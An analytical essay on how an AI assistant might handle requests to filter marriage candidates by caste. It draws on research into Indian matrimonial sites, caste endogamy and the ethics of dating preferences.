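# How an AI assistant should respond when asked to filter marriage partners by caste

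## What is a caste filter, and what could an assistant do when asked to apply one?

A caste filter is a search condition that removes every candidate outside the castes the searcher has chosen. Such filters are standard on Indian matrimonial sites, where people look for a spouse. AI assistants now do some of the same work by turning a user's description of the spouse they want into a search, sorting the results and giving an opinion on them. An assistant told "only show me people from my caste" can comply, decline or take one of several courses in between. Judging between these options requires knowing a little about caste and more about how the search works.

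### Caste and arranged marriage

A caste is a hereditary, ranked social group in South Asia. The word can refer to a *varna* or a *jati*. The varnas are the four classes into which Hindu society was traditionally divided. *Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) lists them from the top as Brahmins (priests and teachers), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders and merchants) and Shudras (labourers). A jati is a narrower group, the local community a person is born into, often with a traditional occupation and a home region. There are thousands of jatis, and a family that says "our caste" usually means its jati. Dalits, the communities that others once treated as "untouchable", are outside and below the four varnas. Their legal category in India is Scheduled Caste.

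Government and survey categories add more terms. *Smart, Responsible, and Upper Caste Only* (Rajadesingan, Mahalingam and Jurgens, 2019) found 352 castes in profiles from Shaadi.com, a leading matrimonial site, and sorted them into Brahmins, Other Forward Castes, Other Backward Castes, Scheduled Castes (SC) and Scheduled Tribes. Users mix these categories with other caste terms, asking for a Brahmin, a particular jati or "anyone but SC".

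Endogamy, marriage within one's own group, keeps groups separate from one generation to the next. It is still the norm in India, where only about 5% of marriages are between people of different castes. Rajadesingan and colleagues note that couples who marry outside their caste can lose their families' support and sometimes face violence.

Most of these marriages are arranged, which is different from forced, because the couple normally meet and either can say no. *The Digital Ghatak* (Sen, 2026) found that families in Kolkata see a marriage as a lifelong alliance between two households and think the young people too inexperienced to decide alone. Parents therefore oversee the search, with help from relatives and, traditionally, from a *ghatak*, a matchmaker who kept registers of family lineages and made matches within the caste.

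Parents often use matrimonial sites on their children's behalf. Relatives had posted 98,658 of the 313,308 profiles that Rajadesingan and colleagues analysed, just under a third, and more than half of those relatives were parents. The share may be falling. Jeevansathi, another large site, reports that families manage 23% of its profiles, down from 33% in 2016, in a press release published by Business Standard as *Marriage Timelines Shift, Remarriage Rises* (2026). This is the company's own count, and it covers only who manages the profile, so parents may still help choose matches when their children run their own accounts.

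### How a site stores caste

A matrimonial profile is a database record with caste as one of its fields. On Shaadi.com, users pick their caste from a list when they register. Anyone whose community is missing should choose "Other", according to the support page *My religion caste mother tongue profession is not listed*. Another support page, *I want to edit the details on my profile*, lists "Community" among the details users can change only once, along with date of birth, gender and height.

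The record also holds what the user wants in a partner. In the period that Rajadesingan and colleagues studied, the Shaadi.com registration form had a box labelled "Caste No Bar" for people who were not particular about a partner's caste. The box was unticked by default, so a user who left it alone counted as closed to intercaste marriage. Rajadesingan said in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Matrimonial website profiles show Indians more open intercaste marriage* that the box was on the first page of the form. The answer also affected who could see the profile.

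So a search on these sites runs in two directions, a point that is easy to miss for anyone used to filtering shoes or flats. Shaadi.com's *Help / FAQs* page makes it explicit by giving each user four lists:

- Preferred Matches: people who fit the user's stated preferences exactly.
- Broader Matches: people who fit some of them and fall slightly outside others.
- Reverse Matches: people whose own preferences the user fits.
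- 2-way Matches: people for whom both hold.

(The help text is an old one. It still offers a search by skin tone, a filter that Shaadi.com has since removed, according to Purohit, Gudimetla and Mukherjee, in *Ethical Dilemmas of [Digital] Indian Matchmaking*, so today's screens may look different.)

Filters on these sites also vary in strictness. In *Bharatmatrimony Launches Patent-Pending Feature "Acceptable Matches"* (2021), BharatMatrimony, a third big service, announced that it would suggest matches based on a user's profile, preferences and behaviour. But users could mark some preferences as mandatory and then receive only exact matches. The same feature limits who sees the user's own profile. Hyperallergic's *The Caste Bias of Tech Platforms* describes caste filters in matrimonial apps as working this way, making a profile visible to some castes and invisible to others. Shaadi.com has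 a milder filter for unwanted messages. According to its page *What is the Contact Filters feature*, messages from members who don't meet the user's criteria, such as age, height or religion, go into a separate "Filtered Out" part of the inbox.

Caste can shape results even where nobody has set a filter. A caste ranking places some castes higher in the results without removing anyone. Sen argues that the sites produce something like this by learning from clicks, so that a user who opens profiles with their own community tag is shown more of them. Her evidence is ethnographic, so it cannot establish what the code does. On its *Help / FAQs* page, Shaadi.com says only that the default order comes from a custom algorithm that maximises responses. The two accounts are compatible, because if people answer approaches from their own caste more often, an algorithm that maximises responses will favour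 same-caste profiles even without a rule about caste.

### From a sentence to a shortlist

An assistant acts as an intermediary between the user and these search tools. Businesses in India already offer this kind of service. Hindustan Times' *Cheat code* describes Wave, an AI companion in the dating app Wavelength, which chatted with one 23-year-old in Bengaluru about her tastes and suggested more than 30 profiles to her. Romeo & Juliet, a British service with plans to launch in India, uses two AIs. The first interviews the client for five minutes. The client then lists non-negotiables, such as a partner's education or politics, and the second AI searches the pool.

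The most direct way to serve a request is to translate it into the fields the site already has. Suppose a user types that he wants an Iyer woman in Chennai, about thirty, with a master's degree (Iyers are a Tamil Brahmin community). The assistant might produce this:

`age 28–32 AND education = postgraduate AND city = Chennai AND caste = Iyer`

The database then searches for profiles that meet these conditions. *A Survey on Open Dataset Search in the LLM Era* (2025) describes language models similarly turning researchers' loose requests for data into explicit conditions before a search. The stakes are different when the search is for a spouse, but the step is the same, and it involves judgement. Here the assistant turned "about thirty" into a five-year range. If the user had asked for a woman "from a good family", which Sen regards as code for caste purity and inherited wealth, the assistant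 would have had to decide whether to fill in the caste field.

A language model can also do without the fields and read the profiles. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) calls this a semantic filter and defines it as

σ(T) = { t ∈ T : M(t, e) = True }

where T is the table of records, t a single record, e a condition in ordinary language and M the language model. The model looks at each record together with the condition and answers true or false, and the filter keeps the records for which the answer is true. In its plain form, a search through 1,000 profiles takes 1,000 such judgements. Nothing in the definition requires a caste field. With "belongs to an upper caste" as the condition, a model could go by a surname or a line about the family's customs, and it could guess wrong.

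An assistant could rank candidates by caste instead of filtering them. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a people search that combines free-form sentences with structured filters such as location and company, and uses a model to score the relevance of results from 0 to 4. A matrimonial assistant that gave lower scores to candidates from other castes would keep everyone on the list, which seems gentler than filtering, but many of those candidates would still go unseen because few people read far down a long list.

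Sometimes a user with no database to filter pastes in a "biodata", the short marriage CV that Indian families exchange, and asks whether to go ahead. Naik and colleagues tested language models in roughly this role. They varied the caste and income in real Shaadi.com profiles and had five families of models rate each profile for social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility, from the standpoint of a bride or groom of a given caste. In this role, caste is one of the reasons behind the model's opinion, where the user may not notice it, and nobody is removed from a list.

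### Requests that differ

"Only my caste" is the simplest request to carry out. The assistant sets one field to one value, which excludes everyone from other castes, whether those castes are ranked above or below the user's.

A user who asks for "No Scheduled Castes" instead accepts nearly every community and rules out the group with the longest history of exclusion. The assistant also needs a list of the castes that count as Scheduled. The Indian government draws up these lists state by state, so a community can be listed in one state but not in another.

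A user who asks for "any upper caste" is willing to marry outside their own caste if the partner's caste ranks high enough. The caste field lists community names without ranking them, so the assistant has to supply the hierarchy itself by deciding which communities count as upper. Even specialists find this awkward. Rajadesingan and colleagues took their classification from a national household survey and still had to leave nearly 4% of profiles under "Other", because the users named no caste or one with no established place in the scheme.

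A mother might write, "Find a girl from our caste for my son." She sets the same condition as someone who asks for "only my caste", but she is not the one getting married. Her son may share her wish, not care, or know nothing about it. Matrimonial companies handle this by presuming consent. Under MarathiMatrimony's *Terms and Conditions of Membership*, a person who creates a profile for a bride or groom is treated as having that person's consent. That presumption covers creating the profile and using the site, but it doesn't establish whether the son wants the caste condition.

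A Dalit user's request for Dalit partners is much like a request for "any upper caste" as a query, because Dalits belong to many jatis and the assistant must again assemble a list. But the user's position is quite different. Sen reports that would-be in-laws often dismiss the achievements of successful lower-caste professionals as an undue benefit of "reservation", India's system of quotas in education and public employment. Rajadesingan and colleagues cite a US survey in which half of Dalit respondents feared being "outed". Someone with that experience may want a household where caste will not come up. Or the user may simply want shared customs, as other people do.

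### Six responses and four standards

The possible responses come down to six:

- *Full compliance*: the assistant applies the caste filter as the user asked, without remark.
- *Refusal*: the assistant declines to search by caste. It may still help with age, education and city, or it may turn down the whole request.
- *Compliance with commentary*: the assistant applies the filter and adds a fact, a question or a moral remark about it. It might mention how many profiles the filter removed, or ask the mother whether her son agrees.
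- *Explicit-only filtering*: the assistant applies a caste filter that the user states, but never suggests, asks about or infers one.
- *Broader default*: the assistant starts with candidates of all castes, or adds them to the results, unless the user narrows the search.
- *Operator-dependent policy*: the assistant's behaviour varies with the product it runs in. The operator is the business that builds the product on an AI model and sets its standing instructions; it may run a general chatbot, or a matrimonial site for a single caste.

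These six options overlap. Full compliance and explicit-only filtering differ only when the user has said nothing about caste. An assistant could also start with a broad search, narrow it on request and comment as it does so. Researchers do not seem to have tested the six against one another, so much of the evidence for and against them has to come from matrimonial sites, human matchmakers and the behaviour of language models in related tasks.

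There are four standards for comparing them. Autonomy is a person's authority and ability to direct their own life by their own reasons. It covers both who gets to decide and whether that person knows enough to decide well. In the mother's request, it concerns two people.

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Purohit and colleagues accuse the matrimonial companies of complicity for facilitating caste division. Anyone extending that charge to an assistant would have to show that the user's choice is a wrong, or part of one, and that running the search contributes enough to make the assistant complicit.

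Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. An assistant that withholds a caste filter because the user would be happier with a wider choice is acting paternalistically. If it withholds the filter because exclusion harms the people excluded, it still interferes with the user's choice, perhaps wrongly, but an objection to paternalism does not apply.

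One test of a policy on caste filters is whether it is consistent across cultures. A policy that makes sense in Chennai should also make sense in New Jersey, and for users elsewhere who filter by religion, sect or race, unless there is a reason to treat these cases differently.

### An invented example

The six responses are easier to compare on one set of numbers. The following case is invented, and its figures describe no real site.

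A user asks an assistant to search a matrimonial database for partners of the user's own caste. The database has 1,000 profiles that match on age, education and city. Of these, 180 belong to the user's caste and would accept the user. The other 820 belong to other castes. Of those 820, 300 say caste does not matter to them, and 520 want a partner from their own caste.

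## How common are caste preferences, and whose are they?

In the invented database, 300 of the 820 people from other castes don't mind which caste they marry into. Whether that is realistic depends on the measure. Nearly all Indians marry within their caste, but fewer insist on it in their profiles. In one study of newspaper advertisements, about a third of the families showed no preference for their own caste when they chose which letters to answer.

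### Marriages across caste lines

The usual national figure for marriage between castes comes from the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, which asked women who were or had been married whether their husband's family belonged to the same caste as the family they were born into. Ray, Roy Chaudhuri and Sahai (2017), in *Whose Education Matters?*, found that 5.82% answered no, with no upward trend over the previous four decades. The urban rate was just over 5%, only slightly above the rural one, according to the Maryland Population Research Center's *Endogamy still dominant in Indian marriages*.

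Each woman answering the survey question decides what counts as a different caste. The researchers therefore don't have to sort thousands of jatis, but a marriage between two neighbouring jatis counts the same as one between a Brahmin and a Dalit.

Interviewers carried out a third round of the national survey between 2022 and 2024. NCAER's *IHDS Research Digest March 2026* (2026), a bulletin by the researchers who run the survey, says they were still cleaning and processing the results, and it gives no new figure for intercaste marriage.

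The most recent large count covers only the southern Indian state of Telangana, whose government collected data on about 35.5 million people door to door in 2024. About 5.6% of households reported an intercaste marriage, according to Open Magazine's *Telangana Caste Survey Finds Inter-Caste Marriage Remains Rare*. This suggests that intercaste marriage is still rare, but the figure can't be compared with the 2011–12 one to show a trend, because it counts households rather than marriages and includes couples who married decades ago.

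Individual castes differ more than the broad categories do. The rate was 5.8% for General castes (those outside the official disadvantaged categories) and 4.9% for Scheduled Castes. But it reached 12% among Iyers and Iyengars, two Tamil Brahmin communities, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana caste survey*, and fell well below the state average among Reddys and Velamas, who are dominant landowners. The experts who analysed the survey suggested that education and city living had weakened the norm for the Brahmin groups.

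### What families will give up for a same-caste match

How often people marry within their caste depends on both their preferences and whom they can find. *Marry for What?* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) separates the two by examining how families chose among candidates. The researchers interviewed 783 families who had placed matrimonial advertisements in a leading Bengali newspaper between October 2002 and March 2003. Each family showed them the letters it had received and said which ones it planned to follow up. The researchers copied up to five of the letters the family planned to follow up and up to ten of the others. At this stage, families knew candidates only from their letters, so the researchers had the same information as the families.

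They then estimated this equation:

y_ij = αX_j + βf(X_i, X_j) + υ_i + ε_ij

y_ij is 1 if family i follows up letter j and 0 if it doesn't. X_j stands for the candidate's characteristics, such as education and looks. The term f(X_i, X_j) compares the candidate with the family's own son or daughter, including whether they share a caste. υ_i accounts for some families being choosier than others, and ε_ij is the unexplained remainder. The coefficients α and β measure how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of a follow-up, so comparing two of them shows how much of one feature would make up for a lack of another.

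Caste strongly affected which candidates got replies. The average reply rate was about 28%, and being of the same caste raised a candidate's chance of a reply by 13 percentage points from families seeking a groom and 17 points from families seeking a bride. A man with no education from the family's own caste was as likely to get a reply as a man of another caste with a master's degree. Families seeking a bride preferred lighter skin, but would accept a woman three shades darker if she was of their own caste. The families were mostly urban and middle class, and 85% of the prospective brides and grooms had a college degree.

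The researchers doubted that caste was only a stand-in for a shared way of life, because the preference stayed strong among the four highest castes, which are culturally close, and because the narrow caste mattered more than the broad group. But they acknowledged that no test can rule out every hidden feature that families associate with caste.

Families differ a lot in how strongly they prefer their own caste, which the averages don't show. When Banerjee and colleagues let the strength of the preference differ between families, about a third showed no preference for their own caste. The share was about 40% among families looking for a groom.

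In *Can't Buy Me Love*, a preliminary draft, Dugar, Bhattacharya and Reiley (2008) studied the same trade-off with an experiment. They placed newspaper advertisements in West Bengal for nine fictitious grooms, of whom three were Brahmins, three Kayasthas (in the middle of the local ranking) and three Namasudras (a Scheduled Caste). Within each caste one groom earned 7,000 rupees a month, one 15,000 and one 35,000. The advertisements drew 1,123 replies from brides' families. Brahmin families sent 59% of their replies to the Brahmin grooms, 24% to the Kayasthas and 17% to the Namasudras.

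Each additional 1,000 rupees a month brought a Namasudra groom about 1.6 more replies from Brahmin families. At that rate, a Namasudra groom earning 7,000 rupees would need about 49,300 more, for a total of about eight times his income, to match a Brahmin groom earning 7,000. This estimate is shaky because that income is far above the highest the researchers advertised. The better-paid grooms also had master's degrees, while the lowest-paid had only bachelor's degrees, so some of the apparent effect of income may be due to education. The published version, *Can't Buy Me Love?* (Dugar, Bhattacharya and Reiley, 2012), also finds, as its main result, that higher-caste families discriminate less against a lower-caste groom as his income rises.

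Both studies describe caste preferences that are strong but negotiable. A caste filter rules out everyone from other castes, whatever their education, income or character, though many of these families would have let such qualities outweigh caste.

### Own caste or higher caste?

A preference for one's own caste and a preference for marrying up can both lead a family to turn down a lower-caste candidate, but they affect the marriage market differently. Banerjee and colleagues call the first horizontal and the second vertical, and they built a model with two castes to show why the difference matters. Caste 1 ranks above caste 2. A person of caste i who marries someone of caste j gets a payoff of A(i, j) × f(x, y), where f measures how good the match is on everything except caste, and

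A(i, j) = 1 + α[β(2 − j) − γ(i − j)²]

In this formula α is how much the person cares about caste at all, β is the attraction of a higher-ranked partner, and γ is the penalty for any difference in caste. (These are not the α and β of the earlier equation.)

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose α is 1, γ is 0.5, and f is 3 when both partners are well educated and 2 when only one is. A well-educated woman of the lower caste can marry a well-educated man of her own caste, for a payoff of 1 × 3 = 3, or a less educated man of the higher caste, for a payoff of (1 + β − 0.5) × 2 = 1 + 2β. If rank doesn't matter to her, β is 0, the second match is worth only 1, and she marries within her caste. If β is 1.5, the second match is worth 4 and she marries up, as she would for any β above 1.

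When preferences are vertical, a high-caste person can trade caste for other qualities in a spouse. The less educated man gets a better-educated wife than he could otherwise have found, and a high-caste person who insists on marrying within the caste gives up a similar trade. When preferences are horizontal, outsiders don't value a person's high caste, so there is nothing to trade. People can find an equally good match within their own caste, as long as each caste has a similar mix of men and women.

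The Bengali families mostly had horizontal caste preferences. Banerjee and colleagues used the families' estimated preferences to simulate marriages with the Gale–Shapley procedure, in which men propose to women in order of preference and each woman keeps her best offer so far, until the matching settles. Between 87% and 97% of the simulated couples shared a caste. When the researchers removed caste from everyone's preferences, that share fell sharply, but people's partners were of much the same age, height and education as before. People therefore gave up almost nothing in other qualities by marrying within their caste, which may be why the habit has survived economic growth.

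The experiment by Dugar and colleagues fits this fairly well. Kayastha families, who rank below Brahmins and above Namasudras, sent 31% of their replies to Namasudras and 27% to Brahmins. If families generally wished to marry up, Brahmins should have received more replies than Namasudras, although some families may have avoided Brahmins because they expected a refusal.

So a user in a large city who asks for "only my caste" probably doesn't have to settle for a less suitable spouse, but someone from a small community, or living far from it, may well have to. The reassurance also doesn't apply to a user who asks for "any upper caste", because that request is vertical.

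### Who says they are open

Rajadesingan and colleagues looked at whether profiles on Shaadi.com were marked as open to intercaste marriage. To find out whether young people were more open than their families, they paired each profile that a person had posted for themselves with one that a family had posted for someone of the same sex, caste and education, similar in age and alike in other recorded respects. Among users in India, 23.94% of the self-posted profiles were open, compared with 20.82% of the family-posted ones.

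The paper calls this difference substantial, but it is three percentage points, and most profiles in both groups were closed. People who choose to post for themselves may also already be more open. Because "closed" was the default, some people probably left it selected through inattention, so the share of closed profiles in each group is hard to trust. The comparison between the groups is less affected, because both saw the same form.

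Brahmins were the least open to intercaste marriage of all the caste groups. The other upper castes were the most open, apart from people who called themselves intercaste. More educated people were more open when they posted their own profiles, but not when their families posted for them. The low figure for Brahmins may be consistent with the high intercaste marriage rates among Telangana's Brahmin communities, because profiles record what people ask for at the start of a largely arranged search, while the marriage rates include people who met on their own and never needed a profile.

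Indians in the United States were less open to intercaste marriage than those in India (13.69% against 22.91%, again after matching). Rajadesingan and colleagues favour the explanation that migrants living as a minority hold on to caste as part of their cultural identity. Users who had grown up in the US were more open than those who had immigrated. But everyone in the US sample was using an Indian matrimonial site, and they may care more about community than Indian Americans who look elsewhere, so the figure is weak evidence about the diaspora as a whole.

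### Has the preference weakened?

According to Jeevansathi's press release in Business Standard, the share of its users who selected caste as a strict partner preference fell from 91% in 2016 to 54% in 2025. In the big cities it was 49%. The release summarises a company report, *The Big Shift*. The Indian Express' *Marrying at 29, ignoring caste* explains that the report combined user data from those years with a 2026 survey of more than 30,000 active users.

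If the company counted correctly, far fewer of its users made caste a hard condition in 2025 than in 2016. This is useful because a strict preference is close to the filter an assistant would apply. But the drop doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since the users of 2025 are largely different people from the users of 2016, and the website may have changed its forms in between.

The ten-point shift from family-run to self-run profiles could explain at most ten points of the reported 37-point fall, even if every family were strict and no individual was. Some of the fall may be a real change of attitude. But the company also has a commercial reason to present its customers as modern, and users who drop the strict setting may still reply mainly to people of their own caste, as most of the Bengali families did.

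### Whose wish does the filter express?

Much of this evidence concerns families' preferences. Banerjee and colleagues interviewed whoever ran the search, usually a parent, an uncle or an older brother. They suspected that this made their simulation overstate same-caste marriage, because many of the real intercaste couples had made "love marriages" that their parents did not plan.

Brides also do not always get to meet the groom and refuse him before the wedding. Ray and colleagues found that almost 70% of women in the 2011–12 survey had first met their husbands on the day of the wedding or of the *gauna*, the ceremony at which a bride married as a child moves to her husband's home. Women's influence has grown. According to NCAER, 12% of women chose their husband themselves in 2022–24 and another 67% chose jointly with their parents, up from 6% and 58% in 2004–05. About a fifth of women still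 had no say in 2022–24.

A caste filter may reflect several different wishes, the simplest being the user's own. Some people want a spouse who cooks the same food and keeps the same festivals, while others think their caste is superior. The second motive is uglier, but a person can hold an ugly preference autonomously. Any reason not to help such a user must therefore come from the filter's effects on other people.

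A second user might not care about caste but want her parents' blessing. That can be a good reason of her own, since she may expect to rely on them for money, childcare or company. In Jeevansathi's survey, reported by The Indian Express, 69% of users and 75% of women said that parental involvement makes the process easier. If she is only passing on an instruction she had no part in making, respect for her autonomy gives much less support to the filter, although she may still decide that it isn't worth arguing about.

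Parents don't always want the filter. Ray and colleagues found that parents had arranged close to 63% of the intercaste marriages in the national survey. The couple's own education made no difference to whether they had married across caste, but ten more years of education for the husband's mother raised the probability by 1.86 percentage points, about a third of the average rate.

When a parent writes the request, we can infer little from the Shaadi.com figures about what the son or daughter wants. Suppose that 20.82% of parents and 23.94% of their children are open to intercaste marriage. Parent and child could then disagree in anywhere from 3% of families, if every open parent has an open child, to 45%, if none does. Andhra Jyothy's *మాకు కులమే ముఖ్యం!* (2026) (roughly, "Caste is what matters to us!") reports from a newspaper survey in the two Telugu-speaking states that parents remain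 firm on caste while young people are becoming more open to intercaste marriage, so some disagreement is likely.

A user may ask for a caste filter out of fear rather than preference. Rajadesingan and colleagues cite research on violence against intercaste couples, including murders, which shows that the danger is real, but not how often it leads people to filter by caste. Someone in that danger might happily marry outside her caste if it were safe, and still have an excellent reason to ask for the filter. Ignoring her request wouldn't restore the freedom those threats have taken from her, and could expose her to harm if a relative saw the results. Help against the threat would do more for her autonomy than showing her more men. NGO networks and government payments for intercaste couples provide some help.

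The hardest case is an adaptive preference, which a person forms because the alternatives are unavailable. The usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman who has always known that her parents would choose a man of their caste may come to want the same, without feeling pressured. A Dalit man whom other families have repeatedly turned down may lose any wish to approach them. Upbringing shapes everyone's tastes, but these preferences are adaptive because they depend on other options being unavailable and would probably change if those options appeared.

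Researchers can rarely observe that directly. In the American profiles, openness rose with the number of potential spouses within 50 miles, as one would expect if wider choice loosened the preference. But Rajadesingan and colleagues point out that open-minded people may move to cities. Women's growing say is another rough clue. If parents were imposing same-caste marriage on unwilling daughters, intercaste marriage should have become more common as daughters gained influence, and the Telangana count shows little sign of a surge. But most women with a say share it with their parents, who can still object.

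Autonomy requires both authority and ability, and a person with adaptive preferences can have the first without much of the second. The woman in the example has full authority over her own marriage, but she is less able to direct her life by her own reasons because she has never had occasion to consider anything else. Satisfying her preference may therefore do little for her autonomy, though this conclusion makes it easy to dismiss what powerless people say they want, when they often understand their situation better than anyone advising them. The sensible response is to give her more options and information and leave the decision with her. The argument doesn't apply to a well-off Brahmin family with dozens of letters to choose from. That family has alternatives, so its preference for Brahmins isn't adaptive in this sense, whatever its origins.

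### What one message reveals

Any of these users could send an assistant the message "Show me only Reddy grooms." The assistant would know the condition and that the user has called it strict. Other wording might reveal more. "For my daughter" identifies a parent, and "my father will throw me out otherwise" gives a reason. Without such words, the assistant can't reliably tell a contented user from a frightened one. Survey averages for Reddys or Brahmins don't help, because they describe groups, and an assistant that guessed a user's motives from her caste would be stereotyping her.

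A user's silence about caste is also hard to interpret, because the user may be open to everyone or may think the matter too obvious to mention. In the Bengali sample, Banerjee and colleagues found that a little over 30% of families advertised for a match from their own caste, 20 to 30% said caste was no bar, and the rest did not mention a preference. Yet 60 to 70% of families favoured their own caste when they answered letters. Roughly three families in ten therefore had a preference they did not state in their advertisement, perhaps because the newspaper printed most advertisements under caste headings anyway.

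Asking the user would settle some of these doubts. It would work well with the mother who hasn't yet consulted her son, but less well with a frightened woman whose brother is reading over her shoulder. The woman with an adaptive preference would sincerely answer that the choice was hers.

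## Should the assistant simply apply the filter?

An assistant that fully complies with the request "Show me only people from my caste" sets the caste field and returns the 180 matching profiles in the invented example, without mentioning the other 820. Most software handles requests this way, and there is a good case for doing so in a search this private.

### The case for doing as the user asks

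Nobody has a right to marry a particular person. An employer who rejects a qualified woman because of her caste denies her a fair chance at a job. A man who won't meet her for the same reason may be behaving badly, but he isn't denying her anything she has a right to. If she had such a right, he would have a duty to court someone he didn't want, and hardly anyone would accept that duty for themselves.

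Choosing a spouse is also among the most personal decisions people make, and the user, not the company behind the assistant, has to live with the result, often in the same house as the in-laws. Emens (2009), in *Intimate Discrimination*, a legal study of race, sex and disability in American dating and marriage, concludes that interfering with people's preferences here would be a gross imposition on their autonomy unless someone could show a substantial harm to weigh against it. She objects to social disapproval as well as legal bans. Such disapproval reminds her of the "conversion therapy" once inflicted on gay people, and she expects that some people, women especially, would take it to heart and give up what they most wanted.

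This argument is weaker when a mother is searching for her son, because she isn't the one getting married. But for adults searching for themselves, full compliance is the least paternalistic of the six responses. It is also easy to apply anywhere, since the assistant never has to decide which preferences are acceptable.

Even the people a filter excludes may benefit from it. Emens points out that when people state their preferences openly, others can avoid approaching someone who would reject them. A person may also find it easier to resent a prejudiced stranger than to wonder what is wrong with herself. But someone with few prospects might prefer to decide for herself whether a partner with some prejudice is better than none, and a filter takes away that choice.

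Finally, a user whose assistant declines to apply the filter can set it in a few seconds on the site's own search form.

### Does caste stand for something else?

Many people who filter by caste would say they want a spouse who speaks the same language at home, eats the same food and has relatives their own family can get on with, rather than caste itself. The caste label is a quick way to ask for all of this.

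This is often reasonable for a jati, which has its own region and customs, but it works less well for the broader categories. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, gave an example in "Annihilation of Caste", a 1936 speech collected in *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar Writings and Speeches* (Ambedkar, 1979). Southern Brahmins were vegetarians, while those of Kashmir and Bengal were not. In diet, southern Brahmins had more in common with Gujaratis, Marwaris and Jains than with other Brahmins.

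A user who cares about language or diet can ask for them directly. Shaadi.com, for example, lists mother tongue separately from caste. If he has already set the language, diet and city and still wants the caste filter, caste must matter to him for some other reason. Emens proposes questions that people could ask themselves about race, and they apply equally well to caste. Which aspect of it matters to me? Is it only an imperfect stand-in for a shared culture? Would it matter less if I changed something about my own life, such as how much I need my parents' approval? She leaves the answers to the person concerned. The Bengali families that Banerjee and colleagues interviewed strongly preferred their own caste even when the alternatives were culturally close, so many users would probably find that their preference isn't only about shared culture.

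A caste filter also selects for kinship ties, which no other search field can replace. Families in the same jati often know each other, can ask around about a groom and will help the couple later. These are real benefits. The relatives all share a caste only because earlier generations married within it, so this defence of the filter is partly circular, but the user can't change whom those generations married.

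None of this helps a user who asks for "any upper caste" or "No Scheduled Castes". He is willing to marry into hundreds of communities with different languages, food and relatives. These communities have their rank in common, or at least the fact that they aren't Dalit.

### How private choices keep caste going

Ambedkar's main contribution to the case against full compliance is his account of what a caste is, in "Castes in India", a paper he read at Columbia University in 1916. Earlier scholars had defined castes by their occupations, their rules about pollution or their refusal to eat with outsiders. One of them, S. V. Ketkar, named membership by birth and a ban on marrying outside the caste as its two essential features. Ambedkar replied that these were the same feature, because if nobody marries out, the only new members are the children of existing ones. He attributed the refusal to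 eat with outsiders to the group's being closed, and ideas about pollution to its religion. He concluded that "caste without endogamy is a fake" and that endogamy is the only characteristic peculiar to caste.

Ambedkar then asked how a group could stay closed. It needs about as many marriageable men as women, and each time a husband or wife dies, the survivor upsets the balance. A widow might marry an outsider, or she might marry inside the caste and leave one fewer man for younger women to marry. Ambedkar explained three old customs as solutions to this problem: burning widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, forbidding widows to remarry, and marrying widowers to girls not yet of age. Historians may doubt that the customs began this way, but the underlying point doesn't depend on it. A caste whose members married outsiders freely would soon have no clear membership.

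If he is right, a caste persists because its members keep marrying each other, and a caste filter helps them do it. Each person may be entitled to make that choice, but together the choices sustain a system that harms people who had no part in those choices.

Each person's share is small, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one of the 300 people in the example who don't mind which caste they marry into comes from a small community. Of the 1,000 men who suit her on age, education and city, 30 belong to her caste and 970 do not. If none of them filters by caste, all 1,000 can find her profile. If half of the 970 do, 515 can, and if all 970 do, only 30 can. Each man's filter lowers the number by just one, so each could truthfully say that he made almost no difference to her.

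Filtering by caste may do more harm by keeping advantages within a caste than by ruling out possible husbands. Simulations by Banerjee and colleagues suggest that most people can find an equally good match within their own caste. But marriage also determines who inherits a house, who lends money to whom and who hears about a job, so when all of a family's in-laws belong to one caste, these advantages stay within it. Ambedkar adds that castes are ranked, and each can take comfort in being above another. A caste that asks to marry into the one above it is told it must also accept marriages with those below, which gives nearly everyone a reason to keep the system as it is.

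In "Annihilation of Caste", Ambedkar called intermarriage "the real remedy" for caste, a passage that Nigam, in *The Real Remedy for Breaking Caste*, says people often quote. The text that follows gives less support to having an assistant promote such marriages. Ambedkar argued that most Hindus did not marry across caste because their religion taught them not to, not because they were inhuman or wrong-headed. He wrote that criticising them for it was futile and that organising intercaste marriages was "like forced feeding". He wanted reformers to attack the authority of the scriptures that taught caste, and he expected people would then intermarry without being told to.

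Ambedkar therefore gives a strong reason to think that caste filters do harm in aggregate, and much less reason to blame the person who uses one. He also gives a reason to doubt that removing the filter would achieve much. People who believe they must marry within their caste will do so with or without a search tool.

### Can a preference be wrong if nobody has a right against it?

I have every right to turn down a marriage partner, but I can still do it for a bad reason. Similarly, nobody has a right to be a guest at my dinner table, but if I invite the whole street except the Dalit family, I have treated them badly.

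In *Sexual Racism*, Bedi argues that racial preferences in dating are a matter of social justice. Almost everyone seeks the opportunity for a romantic relationship in which each person wants the other. This opportunity supports people's self-respect, and money can't reliably buy it. Bedi therefore compares it to what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want. In his view, a just society does not let race limit people's access to such goods in ways that reinforce an existing hierarchy. When people's racial preferences limit access in this way, the result is unjust, even though no one in particular owed anyone a date. Bedi's argument is about race, but he also draws on Martha Nussbaum, who includes caste in her list of the grounds on which people need protection from discrimination.

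Bedi relies heavily on evidence that race isn't standing in for something else. On OkCupid, an American dating site, compatibility scores based on users' answers were about even across racial groups, but reply rates were not. In a Swedish study, researchers randomised the occupations in dating profiles and still found that Arabs were at a disadvantage. He concludes that only racial favouritism or disgust is left to justify the preference.

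This conclusion applies to some caste preferences better than others. Bedi contrasts race with religion, where people are usually thinking about compatibility and the other person can convert. Caste is like race in that a Dalit can't convert into a Brahmin, but a family that wants its own jati may well be thinking about compatibility, as with religion. Bedi's charge is much more convincing against a user who wants "any upper caste", since that preference follows the caste hierarchy.

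Unattractive people also have fewer chances of love, so one objection is that the argument would make everyone who prefers a good-looking partner unjust, which would be an odd conclusion. D'Alessandro (2022) observes in *Is It Bad to Prefer Attractive Partners?* that philosophers condemn favouritism towards attractive people in schools, courts and workplaces, but have rarely examined it in romance. Bedi replies to the objection that societies have not built laws and institutions around height or weight as they have around race. Given the history of untouchability, the same reply can be made about caste. It shows that excluding people by caste is worse than preferring tall men, but preferring tall men may still be wrong to some degree.

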